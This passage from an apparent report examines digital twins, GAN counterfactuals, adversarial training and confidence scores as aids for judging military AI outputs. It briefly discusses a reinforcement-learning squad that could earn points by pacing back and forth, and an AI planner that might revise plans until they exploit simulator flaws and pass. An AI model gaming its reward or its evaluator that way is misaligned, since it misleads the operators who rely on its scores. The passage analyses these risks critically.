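AGAMOTTO is also meant to generate its own plans, and the early results show why operators should be careful with a simulator's scores. Corbett used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring, to train the software to destroy the enemy squad. Training lasted between two and a half and four hours under each of five set-ups. In four of them the squad killed nobody, including the one that earned the highest average reward. Corbett attributes this to the software settling too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring may have contributed. The squad gained 0.002 points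 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and lost only 0.0008 for each that took it farther away, so it could in principle have gained points by pacing back and forth, and a leader who saw only the score could have mistaken that for a good plan.

Other projects are more ambitious but further from use. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is developing "generative wargaming", which is meant to play through thousands of variations on a desktop computer, whereas a staff would traditionally compare about three plans. An opinion article, RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), quotes Bob Chalmers, who leads an analysis section at the laboratory, as saying that explainability will be critical to giving commanders "appropriate confidence" in AI suggestions. He evidently does not expect thousands of runs to be enough by themselves. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated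 Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design that would also require explanations. Its final stage would compare plans in a simulated wargame by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The system would then have to show the commander how it derived each outcome and in which phase of the plan an advantage appeared.

NATO's MAIDEN concept (Military Artificial Intelligence for Decision-making Experimentation in NATO) would use simulation to produce recommendations rather than test them. According to Naval Technology's *DSET 2025 Nato disclose priorities in modelling and simulation* (2025), MAIDEN's developers want to run a simulation hundreds of times, changing a few parameters such as how drones behave, and train a neural network on the results to pick the best course of action.

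The US Marine Corps has wanted to run combat simulations more than 1,000 times to find the probabilities of different outcomes. *Integrating Digital Twin Concepts to Enhance Agility* (Metcalf and Laffey, 2023), a master's thesis by two Marine officers, proposes feeding live data into such simulations so that the system could warn a commander when a plan it had recommended was no longer the best. The thesis is a qualitative study of what a digital twin might do. The Marines' digital twins at the time mostly managed networks and supplies.

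*Predicting Mission Outcomes with Warfighter Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence* (Burnett, Mathey and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin for small units proposed by the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton. Drones scan the ground with lasers to build a terrain model. A simulated squad then crosses it by different routes, so that a commander can compare, for instance, the cover of a forest with the speed of open ground. Other models in the system represent the soldiers' equipment and physical condition.

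These prototypes, concepts and demonstrations do not show whether operators judge plans better with a twin than without one. Giberna and colleagues collected 32 questionnaire responses from defence companies and European ministries, but asked about uses and obstacles. Corbett described AGAMOTTO's benefits as unknown and planned to test it on people, but that study was to measure how much time and mental effort the tool requires of leaders. To find out whether it improves their judgement, researchers could run a seeded-error test in which only some of the leaders use the simulator. Some of the errors should involve things that the simulator leaves out, since a leader who relied on it would be most likely to miss those.

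### Human digital twins

A "human digital twin" is a model of a person. Burnett and colleagues use one to represent a soldier's fitness and fatigue as an input to the simulated mission. Researchers who study trust in AI use the term differently, for software that simulates how a person comes to trust a machine.

In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) build twins of this second kind from language models, which play members of a team that includes an AI. Simulated operators could replace some experiments on people, which are slow and expensive. For example, a designer could try 20 versions of a warning display on simulated operators and test only the best few on real ones.

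*Compound AI for Decision Advantage* (Volkova, Cassani and colleagues, 2025) describes search-and-rescue missions run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with three simulated people: a medic, a combat engineer and a driver who evacuated casualties. A language model wrote a personality profile for each. Their individual ability and their orientation towards the team affected how the missions went. Researchers would need to repeat the missions with soldiers to learn whether this holds for them.

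Nguyen and colleagues discuss several reasons why it might not. Language models have trouble with quantitative reasoning, so a simulated operator's rating of 4 out of 5 may not mean what a person's would. Many current models represent time only as a sequence of events, which makes it hard to study how trust grows or fades over hours. People with a heavy workload may accept more of a machine's suggestions without trusting it more, and a simulated operator might do so for some other reason. Even a perfect model of operators' trust would help designers, not the operator at the river who needs to know whether the tanks will get across.

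### When the AI and the twin share an error

The main technical objection to using a twin as a check is that it may be wrong about the same things as the AI. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The twin "approves" a recommendation whenever enough of its runs succeed, and it approves 90 per cent of the right ones. Its value then depends on how many of the wrong ones it approves. The table shows what would happen to the 100 recommendations.

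| Share of wrong recommendations approved | Approved (right / wrong) | Chance that an approved one is right | Rejected (right / wrong) | Chance that a rejected one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72 / 6 | about 92% | 8 / 14 | about 36% |
| 80% | 72 / 16 | about 82% | 8 / 4 | about 67% |

An operator who is 80 per cent confident in a recommendation might test it on a digital twin that approves 90 per cent of correct recommendations. If the twin also approves 30 per cent of wrong ones, its approval should raise the operator's confidence to about 92 per cent. If it approves 80 per cent of wrong ones, its approval should raise confidence only to about 82 per cent. These figures come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of 4 to 1 by the ratio of the two approval rates. That ratio is 3 for the better twin (90 divided by 30) and 1.125 for the worse one (90 divided by 80).

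An operator could easily miss the difference, because both twins pass most of the recommendations they test. An operator who accepted every recommendation the better twin passed and rejected the rest would make 86 correct decisions in 100. Doing the same with the worse twin would yield 76, which is 4 fewer than the operator would get by ignoring the twin and accepting every recommendation. The better twin has a d′, a measure of how well right answers are separated from wrong ones, of about 1.8, compared with about 0.4 for the worse twin.

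The simplest way for the AI and the twin to share an error is to use the same intelligence. If a report puts the enemy's guns in the wrong valley, the AI will plan around that valley, and the plan will appear to avoid the guns when tested in the twin. The AI and the twin can also share a simulator. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) describes training AI models on the simulators inside digital twins, and MAIDEN's neural network would learn in a similar way. AGAMOTTO's plan generator learns inside RIDE, and Corbett suggests using RIDE again to estimate the casualties its plans would cause. Soldiers in RIDE cannot take cover in buildings, so a plan that works only because the defenders stay in the street would do well in both training and testing.

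The problem may get worse if the AI can revise its plan until it passes in the twin. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* describes such a loop in materials science, where an AI suggests a design, a simulation evaluates it and the AI tries again. With battle plans, the AI would search for good plans and, in effect, for mistakes in the simulator that make bad plans look good, and the operator would see only the plans that passed.

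A digital twin is most useful when its errors come from a different source than the AI's. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, a planning tool based on a language model, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Pfaff adds that such a tool would guess if asked to account for terrain or movement rates. A simple simulator that calculates travel times from a map and each vehicle's speed could catch many of those guesses, even if it was crude otherwise.

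Testers can also use seeded errors to measure how many wrong recommendations a twin approves. It matters even more here than in tests of operators that the seeded errors resemble the AI's real ones, because the twin is likely to share the AI's mistakes. A twin might catch 70 per cent of the errors that testers invent but only 20 per cent of those the AI makes.

### Validating the twin

The margin of 3 percentage points in the river example measures only how far the result of 1,000 runs might differ from the result of an unlimited number of runs of the same simulation. With 10,000 runs, the margin would shrink to less than 1 point, but the simulation would be no closer to the real river. To find out how close it is, engineers have to compare its results with real events.

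Engineers can check a simulator's accuracy fairly well for physical matters, for example by driving real tanks over the same ground as the simulated ones and comparing the times. The simulator's results hold only within its validity domain, the range of conditions in which engineers have shown it to be accurate. Outside that range, it still produces a success rate that looks just as precise.

Corbett acknowledges that AGAMOTTO's simulated squad only walks in a standard formation. Real squads send a few soldiers ahead to scout, move in bounds while others cover them, and call in drones or indirect fire such as mortars. Corbett judges that the results may be shallow but not useless, and that leaders could still use them to plan timings, firing positions and casualty evacuation. Some omissions could also bias the results. For example, a simulator in which defenders cannot enter buildings will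 probably make attacking a village look easier than it is.

Developers sometimes validate one simulation with another. Burnett and colleagues report validating their model of soldiers' performance through simulations designed to replicate mission demands, and they fed the model synthetic data. This kind of check can reveal programming mistakes, but if the simulated missions misrepresent how soldiers tire, a model that matches them will still mispredict how real soldiers perform.

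A digital twin can become inaccurate within hours. Metcalf and Laffey point out that a recommendation may be obsolete by the time a commander has reviewed it, and that one based on faulty or outdated data can do more harm than having no data. Live feeds help, but units in combat often limit their transmissions to stay hidden. Giberna and colleagues note that developers then use simulation to fill the gaps in the data. Unless the display distinguishes reported positions from estimated ones, an operator may mistake an estimate for evidence from the field.

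Success rates are much harder to validate than travel times. If a twin is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 plans it rates at a 70 per cent chance of success should succeed. But an army carries out only the plans it chooses, and each only once. Nobody finds out how the other plans would have done, or how many good ones were rejected because the twin underrated them.

The enemy is the hardest thing to model. Friendly vehicles can report their position and fuel to the twin, but enemy vehicles do not, and enemy commanders hide their intentions and react to what friendly forces do. The operator at the river treated the loss of the bridge as a matter of chance and worked out that the northern road was worth taking if that chance was below 29 per cent. But an enemy who realises that the attack depends on the bridge will try to destroy it, and the figure to plan on is then 31 per cent, not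 72. Pfaff describes targeting as a problem in which each side has to choose its best action without knowing what the other will do. A twin can run a plan against a range of enemy responses, as Corbett intends AGAMOTTO to do, and an operator can then look at the worst credible result as well as the average. However, somebody has to put those responses into the simulation, and an enemy seeking surprise will prefer a response that was left out.

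### Pfaff's measures of fit

According to Pfaff, operators cannot learn to trust some AI outputs, including those about enemy intent, in the usual way. Philosophers call this usual way computational reliabilism and first developed it for computer simulations. It holds that people may trust an opaque program if testers have verified and validated it, it performs robustly in varied conditions, it has a good record of successes, and experts find its assumptions sound. Pfaff accepts that this works reasonably well for a program that identifies vehicles.

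Reliability scores work badly for plans and forecasts. They count right answers, but evaluators often cannot say which plans were right, because a failed plan may have been the best one available. Pfaff adds that past performance gives little assurance in a new situation, and an adaptive enemy keeps creating new situations. An output can also be accurate but useless to the commander.

Pfaff warns that commanders who instead judge a plan by their own experience can reinforce their biases. Pfaff's example is the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War, in which the Union general Ulysses S. Grant went against the accepted principles of the time by leaving his supply lines and marching between two enemy forces with no protected line of retreat. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see the possibilities Grant saw, and neither had an independent way to estimate the chance of success.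 The plan worked, although Pfaff allows that it may have been a gamble. A simulation built on the accepted principles would probably have given it a low score.

Pfaff's alternative is to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures by how well it fits the environment it works in, much as a biologist might judge an animal's senses. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, defines three measures:

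- Representational fit: whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without costing its users too much effort.
- Inferential fit: whether the people and the software together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action, without relying on spurious correlations.
- Output and adaptive fit: whether those explanations lead to timely and appropriate decisions, and whether feedback makes the staff revise its picture and improve.

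Staffs would assess these in every decision cycle and watch for signs that their understanding was diverging from events. At the river, representational fit would be poor if the twin showed the bridge as intact based on a week-old photograph and did not give the photograph's date. Inferential fit would be poor if the staff accepted the 72 per cent without asking what it depended on. Adaptive fit would be poor if the tanks found the bridge destroyed and the next night's plan again assumed that every bridge was intact. The proposal's main strength is that an inspector could find all of these faults without knowing whether the northern road had been the right choice.

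The last measure is harder to apply, because someone has to judge which decisions were appropriate and whether they are improving. Pfaff suggests that a system need only succeed often enough, as a predator need not catch all its prey. That success rate is still a reliability score, and it is no easier to collect for the whole staff than for the model. By a standard statistical calculation, a staff would need about 350 plans under each of two ways of working to show that one succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. A cell that matches weapons to targets might reach that number in a few days, but a headquarters planning river crossings would not.

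Pfaff also adopts "cognitive resonance", which Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations. This measure is hard to reconcile with the warning about bias. A system could score well by confirming what commanders already believed, and Grant's plan would have had little resonance for Sherman. Resonance alone would not expose such a system, though the other measures might.

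Simulation solves only part of the problem that Pfaff describes. A good model of movement can answer whether the tanks can cross in time if the bridge stands and the enemy takes an hour to react. That question is close to what Kay and King call a puzzle, but how long the enemy will take to react is still a mystery. The operator no longer has to trust the plan as a whole, but does have to trust its assumptions and the simulator, which may be as opaque to the operator as the AI. Simulation is worthwhile when it exposes an assumption that the staff can check, such as whether the bridge stands. When it exposes a guess about the enemy's intentions, the commander faces the same judgement as before, and the percentage from the simulator can make the answer look more certain than it is.

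## Adversarially trained networks as explanation and testing aids

One proposed way to show an analyst why Maven labelled a vehicle a tank is to provide an altered copy of the image that the classifier would label "truck", so that the analyst can compare the two and see what made the difference. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which is two networks trained against each other, can produce such images. Testers also use GANs to generate difficult cases and find out where a system fails. Adversarial training, despite its similar name, does not need a GAN. It trains the classifier itself on inputs altered to fool it, which makes the classifier more robust and can also make it easier to explain.

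### How a GAN makes a counterfactual

One of a GAN's two networks, the generator, makes synthetic images. The other, the discriminator, estimates how likely an image is to be real. In the original design, the generator G turns random numbers z into an image G(z), and the discriminator D gives each image a score between 0 and 1. Training looks for the solution to a contest over a single quantity:

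min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is an average over many examples. The discriminator raises the total by scoring real images near 1 and synthetic ones near 0. If it gives real images 0.9 and synthetic ones 0.1, the total is about −0.21. The generator lowers the total by making images that the discriminator scores as real. Once the discriminator can't distinguish real images from synthetic ones, it scores everything 0.5 and the total is about −1.39.

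This objective rewards realism but does not include the classifier that an operator wants explained. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) adds the classifier to the objective. It builds on CycleGAN, an existing design with two generators. For vehicle images, one generator would turn tanks into trucks and the other would turn trucks into tanks. An image sent through both should come back unchanged, and training penalises any difference, which discourages needless alterations. Training also penalises a generator for altering an image that already belongs to the target class.

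Mertes and colleagues then added a term that runs each altered image through the classifier and penalises the generator if the label has not changed. For turning a tank into a truck, the penalty would be:

‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²

C(G(x)) is the classifier's pair of probabilities for "tank" and "truck". If the altered image still scores 0.9 for tank and 0.1 for truck, the penalty is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is 0.02.

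In a test on a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, 94.68 per cent of the images altered using the added term changed the classifier's answer. For an ordinary CycleGAN trained on the same two sets of X-rays, the figure was 37.75 per cent. The CycleGAN had learned how sick and healthy lungs differ in the data, but the classifier did not necessarily rely on those differences.

Some researchers deliberately leave out the classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) separate what two sets of medical images share from what distinguishes them, and swap only the distinguishing part. They present the results' lower sensitivity to a classifier's biases as an advantage. However, for an analyst deciding whether to believe a classifier's label, the picture should show those biases.

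A simpler method would be to adjust the pixels directly, without a generator, until the label changes. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) explains that this tends to fail because it is prone to producing adversarial examples, in which changes too small to see cause a large change in the classifier's output. An analyst would then see two apparently identical tanks with different labels. This would warn the analyst that the classifier is fragile, but it would not show which features lead the classifier to label an image as a truck.

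### Turning a tank into a truck

Suppose a classifier gives a vehicle at the edge of a wood a 92 per cent probability of being a tank. The analyst asks for a counterfactual, and the generator returns an image that the classifier labels "truck" with 95 per cent probability. In the new image, the vehicle has a cargo bed instead of a gun barrel and turret, and the churned mud under it has become a smooth track.

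The analyst cannot yet tell which of these changes mattered. The generator may have smoothed the mud because the classifier relies on it, or because most trucks in the generator's training images were on roads. The software can test this by applying each change separately to the original image and running the classifier again. If removing the barrel and turret lowers the tank score from 92 to 15 per cent and smoothing the mud lowers it only to 91, the classifier relied on the vehicle. If smoothing the mud lowers the score to 20 per cent and removing the barrel and turret hardly changes it, the classifier relied largely on the mud. The analyst should then check "tank" labels on churned ground, and also "truck" labels on roads, where the classifier could mistake a real tank for a truck for the same reason.

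Some changes may matter only in combination, so testing them one at a time can miss their effect. The generator also has to produce the right change. Even a perfect counterfactual only explains the classifier's output and does not verify what the vehicle is, so an inflatable decoy with a convincing barrel could produce the same sensible-looking pair of images as a real tank.

Computing time would probably not be the main obstacle. The GAN in *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) took about a hundredth of a second to make a counterfactual, though for the small frames of an old video game. An analyst would take longer to compare the counterfactual with the original image, which would leave less time for looking at the sensor data.

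The number of labels is a larger obstacle. Mertes and colleagues' design needs a separate pair of generators for every pair of labels, so a classifier with 20 vehicle types would need 190 pairs of generators. Huber and colleagues used StarGAN, in which a single generator handles several targets. The software would still have to choose whether to show the analyst a truck, a bulldozer or a self-propelled gun, and each comparison could draw attention to a different part of the tank.

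### What people learned from the pictures

Mertes and colleagues tested their counterfactuals on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom reported any experience in healthcare. Each participant saw 12 X-rays with one of three aids: the GAN's counterfactuals, or heat maps made by LIME or LRP, two methods that highlight the areas that mattered to a classifier. The classifier was wrong about six of the X-rays. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's, and then learned the classifier's actual diagnosis.

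People shown counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers much better than people shown either kind of heat map, by about one and a half standard deviations. They were also better at describing what the classifier relied on, which was cloudiness in the lungs. Some participants shown heat maps thought it relied on the spine, the abdomen or the armpits. The counterfactual group was also more confident in its predictions, but only when they were correct.

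However, the prediction task may have overstated how much the counterfactuals helped participants understand the classifier. Participants could see the altered X-ray while they made their prediction, and the generator was designed to move each image towards the opposite label. If it had added cloudiness, the classifier must have labelled the original healthy. A participant who noticed this could work out the answer without understanding anything else about the classifier. Showing people some counterfactuals first and then asking about new X-rays without them would have been a stricter test. The participants' descriptions of the classifier's reasoning are harder to attribute to this shortcut, since they had to put into words what the pictures had in common.

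The study also had no group without an explanation aid, so it does not show how much the counterfactuals helped compared with the X-rays alone. More important for a military user, predicting a classifier's output is different from judging whether that output is right. Someone could correctly predict that the classifier will label a healthy lung diseased and still believe the diagnosis.

Participants' stated trust was a poor guide to how well they understood the classifier. Those shown counterfactuals trusted the system more than those shown LRP heat maps, but not significantly more than those shown LIME, who had predicted the classifier's decisions far less well. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust may have been unjustified. A developer who asked only about trust could have concluded that LIME worked about as well as counterfactuals.

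Huber and colleagues applied the idea to software that chooses actions, which is closer to the problem of judging a plan. In one of their Pac-Man examples, an agent does not take the shortest route to a pill, and a viewer cannot tell whether it has failed to find the route or is avoiding a ghost. The counterfactual shows the same maze without the ghost, and there the agent takes the short route. For the river crossing discussed earlier, a planning tool could similarly find a change to the map that would make it recommend the southern road, so the operator would not have to think of the bridge first.

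Participants studied three agents that Huber and colleagues had trained to pursue different goals, such as eating power pills or staying away from ghosts. They then said which objects mattered most to each agent, scoring up to three points. The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 points. The 28 who saw counterfactuals from an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw those from the new GAN averaged 1.65.

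This better understanding did not help them decide when to rely on an agent. As a test of calibrated trust, participants chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive. The three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues note that people also need to know which strategy suits the goal. For instance, participants might assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn very high rewards by eating blue ghosts. Experienced officers may know better which strategies suit the goals in their own work than the participants did in Pac-Man, but whether counterfactuals would improve the officers' choices is an open question.

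Participants did not like the aid either. On a five-point scale, those without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 in the first task, against 3.20 for those with the older method. The new GAN's users were no more satisfied than either group, and some complained of flaws in the pictures. If the researchers had relied on satisfaction scores, they might have dropped an aid that people learned from.

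There are two reasons for caution about the gain in understanding. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the new GAN's group and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals. This could apply only to people who were shown them, so the remaining GAN users may have been more diligent. The counterfactual pictures were also often wrong. For the three Pac-Man agents, the new GAN's pictures led to the intended action in only 46 to 59 per cent of cases. A tool for operators could check every picture this way and withhold those that fail.

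No published study appears to have had soldiers or military analysts use GAN counterfactuals to judge a system's outputs. Work on military sensors has mostly involved other aids or other users. For example, *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Nambiar, 2024) uses LIME to explain a classifier of sonar images, including images of mines.

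### Whether the picture explains the classifier

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that using a GAN to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. A change the GAN makes to an image may reflect the classifier's decision, what the generator has learned about realistic images, or an accident of training, and the viewer cannot easily tell which.

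A changed label is not enough to make a counterfactual image a good explanation of a classifier. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) compares three ways of altering a handwritten 9 so that a classifier labels it a 7. One method seeks only the smallest change and returns an image that looks almost exactly like the original 9. Another uses a separate generative model and returns a much more plausible 7, but its plausibility comes partly from the generative model, so the image no longer depends only on the classifier.

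Kelly and colleagues retested GANterfactual on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled healthy. On the brain scans, it usually changed the label but altered the images heavily. On two of the four distance measures, every altered scan was farther from its original than 99 per cent of pairs of scans in the data set were from each other. The altered scans also looked very similar, as if the GAN had learned to turn every scan into nearly the same image. If a vehicle GAN turned every tank into the same truck, an analyst would learn little about why the classifier had labelled a given vehicle a tank. Kelly and colleagues trained the GAN with its default settings, however, and more tuning might have improved it.

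Their own method uses no generator. A program called ReX covers up parts of diseased images to find small sets of pixels that are enough for the classifier's diagnosis. To explain a "healthy" label, the method finds a similar diseased image, takes the pixel values that mattered there, and shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards them until the label changes. The best version succeeded on 85 per cent of the brain scans and 67 per cent of the skin images, and its images stayed much closer to the originals than the GAN's did.

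Kelly and colleagues consider it acceptable in an audit if the altered patch does not look like a tumour. If a meaningless smudge can change the diagnosis, the auditor should know. The same could apply to a grey smear that makes a classifier label a truck as a tank. But an analyst with only a minute may not be able to interpret a smear, whereas they would notice a missing gun barrel immediately. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find their images useful.

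*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets out three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The image should be realistic, slight variations of it should get the same new label, and the edit should follow the direction in which the classifier's answer changes fastest. The paper also measures how many counterfactuals change the answer of a retrained classifier, to filter out those that depend on accidents of training. This check is sensible for finding features that any good classifier would use. However, the operator has to judge the classifier in service, including the effects of those accidents, and the check could discard a counterfactual that reveals one of its real quirks.

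Another response is to show how uncertain the GAN is. Basak, Swamidurai and Raglin (2026), one of whom is at the US Army's research laboratory, propose this in *Uncertainty-of-Information-Driven GAN (UoI GAN)*. They note that GANs, unlike predictive models, do not explicitly measure confidence, and that average performance scores can hide important failures. Their redesigned GAN estimates uncertainty from how much its outputs vary and turns the result into simple signals for decision-makers.

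In the tank example, a tool of this kind might generate 50 trucks from the same image. If the barrel disappeared in all 50 but the mud changed in only ten, the display could mark the change to the mud as uncertain. But a generator can be consistently wrong about the classifier. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that a GAN might turn every tank into the same truck, and its outputs would then vary so little that it would appear certain. The proposal's abstract calls the signals interpretable but mentions no trial with decision-makers.

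### Generating cases that make a system fail

GANs can also help testers find a system's weaknesses before an operator encounters them. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) observes that companies generally harden commercial AI through continual testing, user feedback and quick fixes. The consequences of failures along the way are acceptable for these companies, but armed forces have stronger reasons to look for failures before fielding a system.

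Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems*, propose a method for doing so, developed by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the company Information Systems Laboratories. They illustrate it with an airborne radar that uses deep learning to find moving vehicles on the ground. A blog post with the same title, *A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems* (2025), summarises the method and the results of each phase:

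- Baseline: testers run the system many times on a digital twin of the radar and its surroundings. They used the simulator RFView to produce 5,000 radar maps of a stretch of the southern Californian coast. The best of three detection networks reported no false targets and missed none.
- Excursion: testers deliberately vary the conditions. They made the clutter, the unwanted echoes from the ground, four times as strong. Performance fell considerably, and the engineers responded by enlarging the antenna from 50 elements to 200.
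- Black swan: a GAN generates cases far from the norm, in the hope of finding dangerous ones that no tester would have thought of.

The GAN's main advantage was speed. It produced a clutter map in under 4 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for RFView. In an hour, the GAN could produce about 900,000 maps and RFView about 4,000. If one map in 100,000 made the detector fail, testers could expect to find about nine failures in an hour of the GAN's maps and probably none in an hour of RFView's.

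This works only if the GAN generates the rare maps. The minimax objective rewards a generator for resembling its training data, so it is most likely to leave out unusual cases. Testers could compensate by searching for the random inputs that produce the detector's worst errors. According to the blog summary, the demonstration showed that the GAN could generate realistic clutter, including the effects of rivers and lakes, which is a useful first step but does not show that it can reveal failures nobody expected.

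*EdgeAgentX-DT* (2025) offers some evidence that generated cases can help software handle unexpected conditions, but not that they help people judge the software. The paper describes software that manages a simulated battlefield communications network and learns on a digital twin. When the researchers removed the scenarios created by generative AI but kept the twin, the software coped less well with a new combination of jamming and equipment failure.

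A generated failure may also be an artefact of the generator. If a detector misses a vehicle in a radar image that no real radar could produce, engineers may waste time fixing it. *X-Fake* (2024) uses counterfactuals to look for this problem in simulated radar images. An evaluation network estimates how useful a simulated image is for training other models, and a generator then makes the smallest changes to the image that would improve the estimate. The changed pixels show the developer which details were inauthentic. The evaluation network can also be wrong, so testers still need some real images. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, says more broadly that digital engineering cannot replace testing complex phenomena in the real world.

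Most of this reaches an operator only indirectly. The redesigned radar would perform better, but its crew would be no better at recognising when it is wrong. Testers could help by turning the failures they find into warnings. If the detector does badly once clutter is four times the baseline, the radar could measure the clutter and mark detections made above that level. Operators would then have a reason to check more in bad conditions and less in good ones, which is what Lee and See mean by temporal specificity. Generated failures could also be seeded into training, so that crews learn what a missed vehicle looks like.

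Such warnings would be easy to write for a single measurable condition like clutter, but a black swan may be a combination of terrain, weather and movement that nobody can describe in one line on a screen. There seems to be no published test of whether either kind of warning makes operators better at rejecting false detections.

### Training a classifier to resist small changes

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its goal as:

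min over θ of: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the classifier's internal settings. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The inner part is a search for the alteration δ that increases the loss the most within a permitted set Δ, which might allow every pixel to change by a tiny amount. A common method repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls them back whenever they exceed the limit. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats both steps many times.

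This resistance can reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial data set in which one feature matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time and many others are each only slightly informative about it. In a picture of a tank, the strong feature might be the gun barrel and the weak ones faint textures in the paint and the ground. An ordinary classifier combines the weak features and is right more than 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can push its accuracy below 1 per cent. An adversarially trained classifier relies on the strong feature alone and is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

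With those figures, the adversarially trained classifier is more accurate overall than the standard one if an enemy alters more than about 4 per cent of the images. On unaltered images, it makes at least five times as many mistakes. An operator who switched to it from the standard classifier would have to trust it less in ordinary conditions and more under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on real images when training data was plentiful. With few examples, it sometimes improved accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. That is mildly encouraging for armed forces, which often have little combat data, but the effect was weaker on photographs.

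The benefit for explanation comes from the classifier's input gradients, which measure, for each pixel, how much the answer would change if that pixel changed slightly. An ordinary classifier's gradients often look like noise when drawn as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers much more closely matched the parts of an image that people see as important. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same with randomized smoothing, another way to make classifiers robust. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have such gradients and found that they became more robust.

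Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for why robust classifiers' gradients align with human perception. Some changes to an image, such as giving a tank a longer barrel, produce another realistic image, while others, such as adding random speckle, do not. Robust classifiers respond less to the unrealistic changes, so their gradients mostly reflect the realistic ones. They also show that an ideal classifier's gradients would highlight only the parts of an image that distinguish one label from another, and would ignore an irrelevant background. They distinguish weak, well-aligned and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy and the look of the gradients differently. A classifier that ignored every change would be perfectly robust, but it would also miss differences that matter, such as the length of the barrel.

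A readable gradient may not be a faithful explanation, and Srinivas and colleagues warn that some methods produce striking maps unrelated to how the model behaves. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, so a vendor could in principle make the gradients look sensible while leaving the labels unchanged. This is harder to do with robust classifiers because adversarial training uses the gradients to find its attacks.

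There is less evidence that these gradients help people than the term "perceptually aligned" suggests. Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment by comparing the gradients with those of generative models, not by asking people to use them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that human alignment still needs a rigorous definition. An analyst might find a map that neatly outlines a vehicle more convincing than a noisy one, even when the label is wrong. Researchers could test this by showing analysts both kinds of map with correct and incorrect labels, and counting how many labels they accept in each combination.

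Robust classifiers can also produce counterfactuals without a GAN. Kaur and colleagues describe repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the classifier's score for another label. With an ordinary classifier, the result is usually a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained one it looks strikingly like the new class. The truck that an analyst saw would then come from the classifier's own gradients rather than from a GAN, which would be a second black box.

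This works directly only if the deployed classifier is robust. Otherwise, developers may have to borrow a robust model to help make the pictures, and the original objection applies again. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, try to avoid borrowing one by using the ordinary classifier's gradients to choose what to alter. They still need a separate image generator, a diffusion model, to make the result realistic.

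For a military buyer, the most important part of the formula may be Δ, the set of permitted alterations. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the application, and most research uses small changes to pixels. A classifier trained on such changes might no longer mistake a subtly altered turtle for a gun, but a camouflage net or an inflatable tank changes far more of the image. An operator therefore learns little from the word "robust" in a vendor's brochure without a list of the alterations the training covered.

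## Confidence displays, feature attributions and written reasons

The most common explanation aids are a percentage beside a label, a coloured patch over an image, and a paragraph of reasons under a plan. Each can be wrong even when the output it accompanies is right.

### What a confidence score means

A classifier usually finishes by converting its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100, such as 92 per cent for "tank" and 8 per cent for "truck". Nothing in that arithmetic guarantees that such labels are right 92 per cent of the time. A score is statistically calibrated if, among all the labels that receive a score of p, a share p are correct:

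P(label is correct | score = p) = p

The calibration of a confidence score is a property of the software, distinct from the calibration of the operator's trust. An operator who believed a badly calibrated score would have badly calibrated trust.

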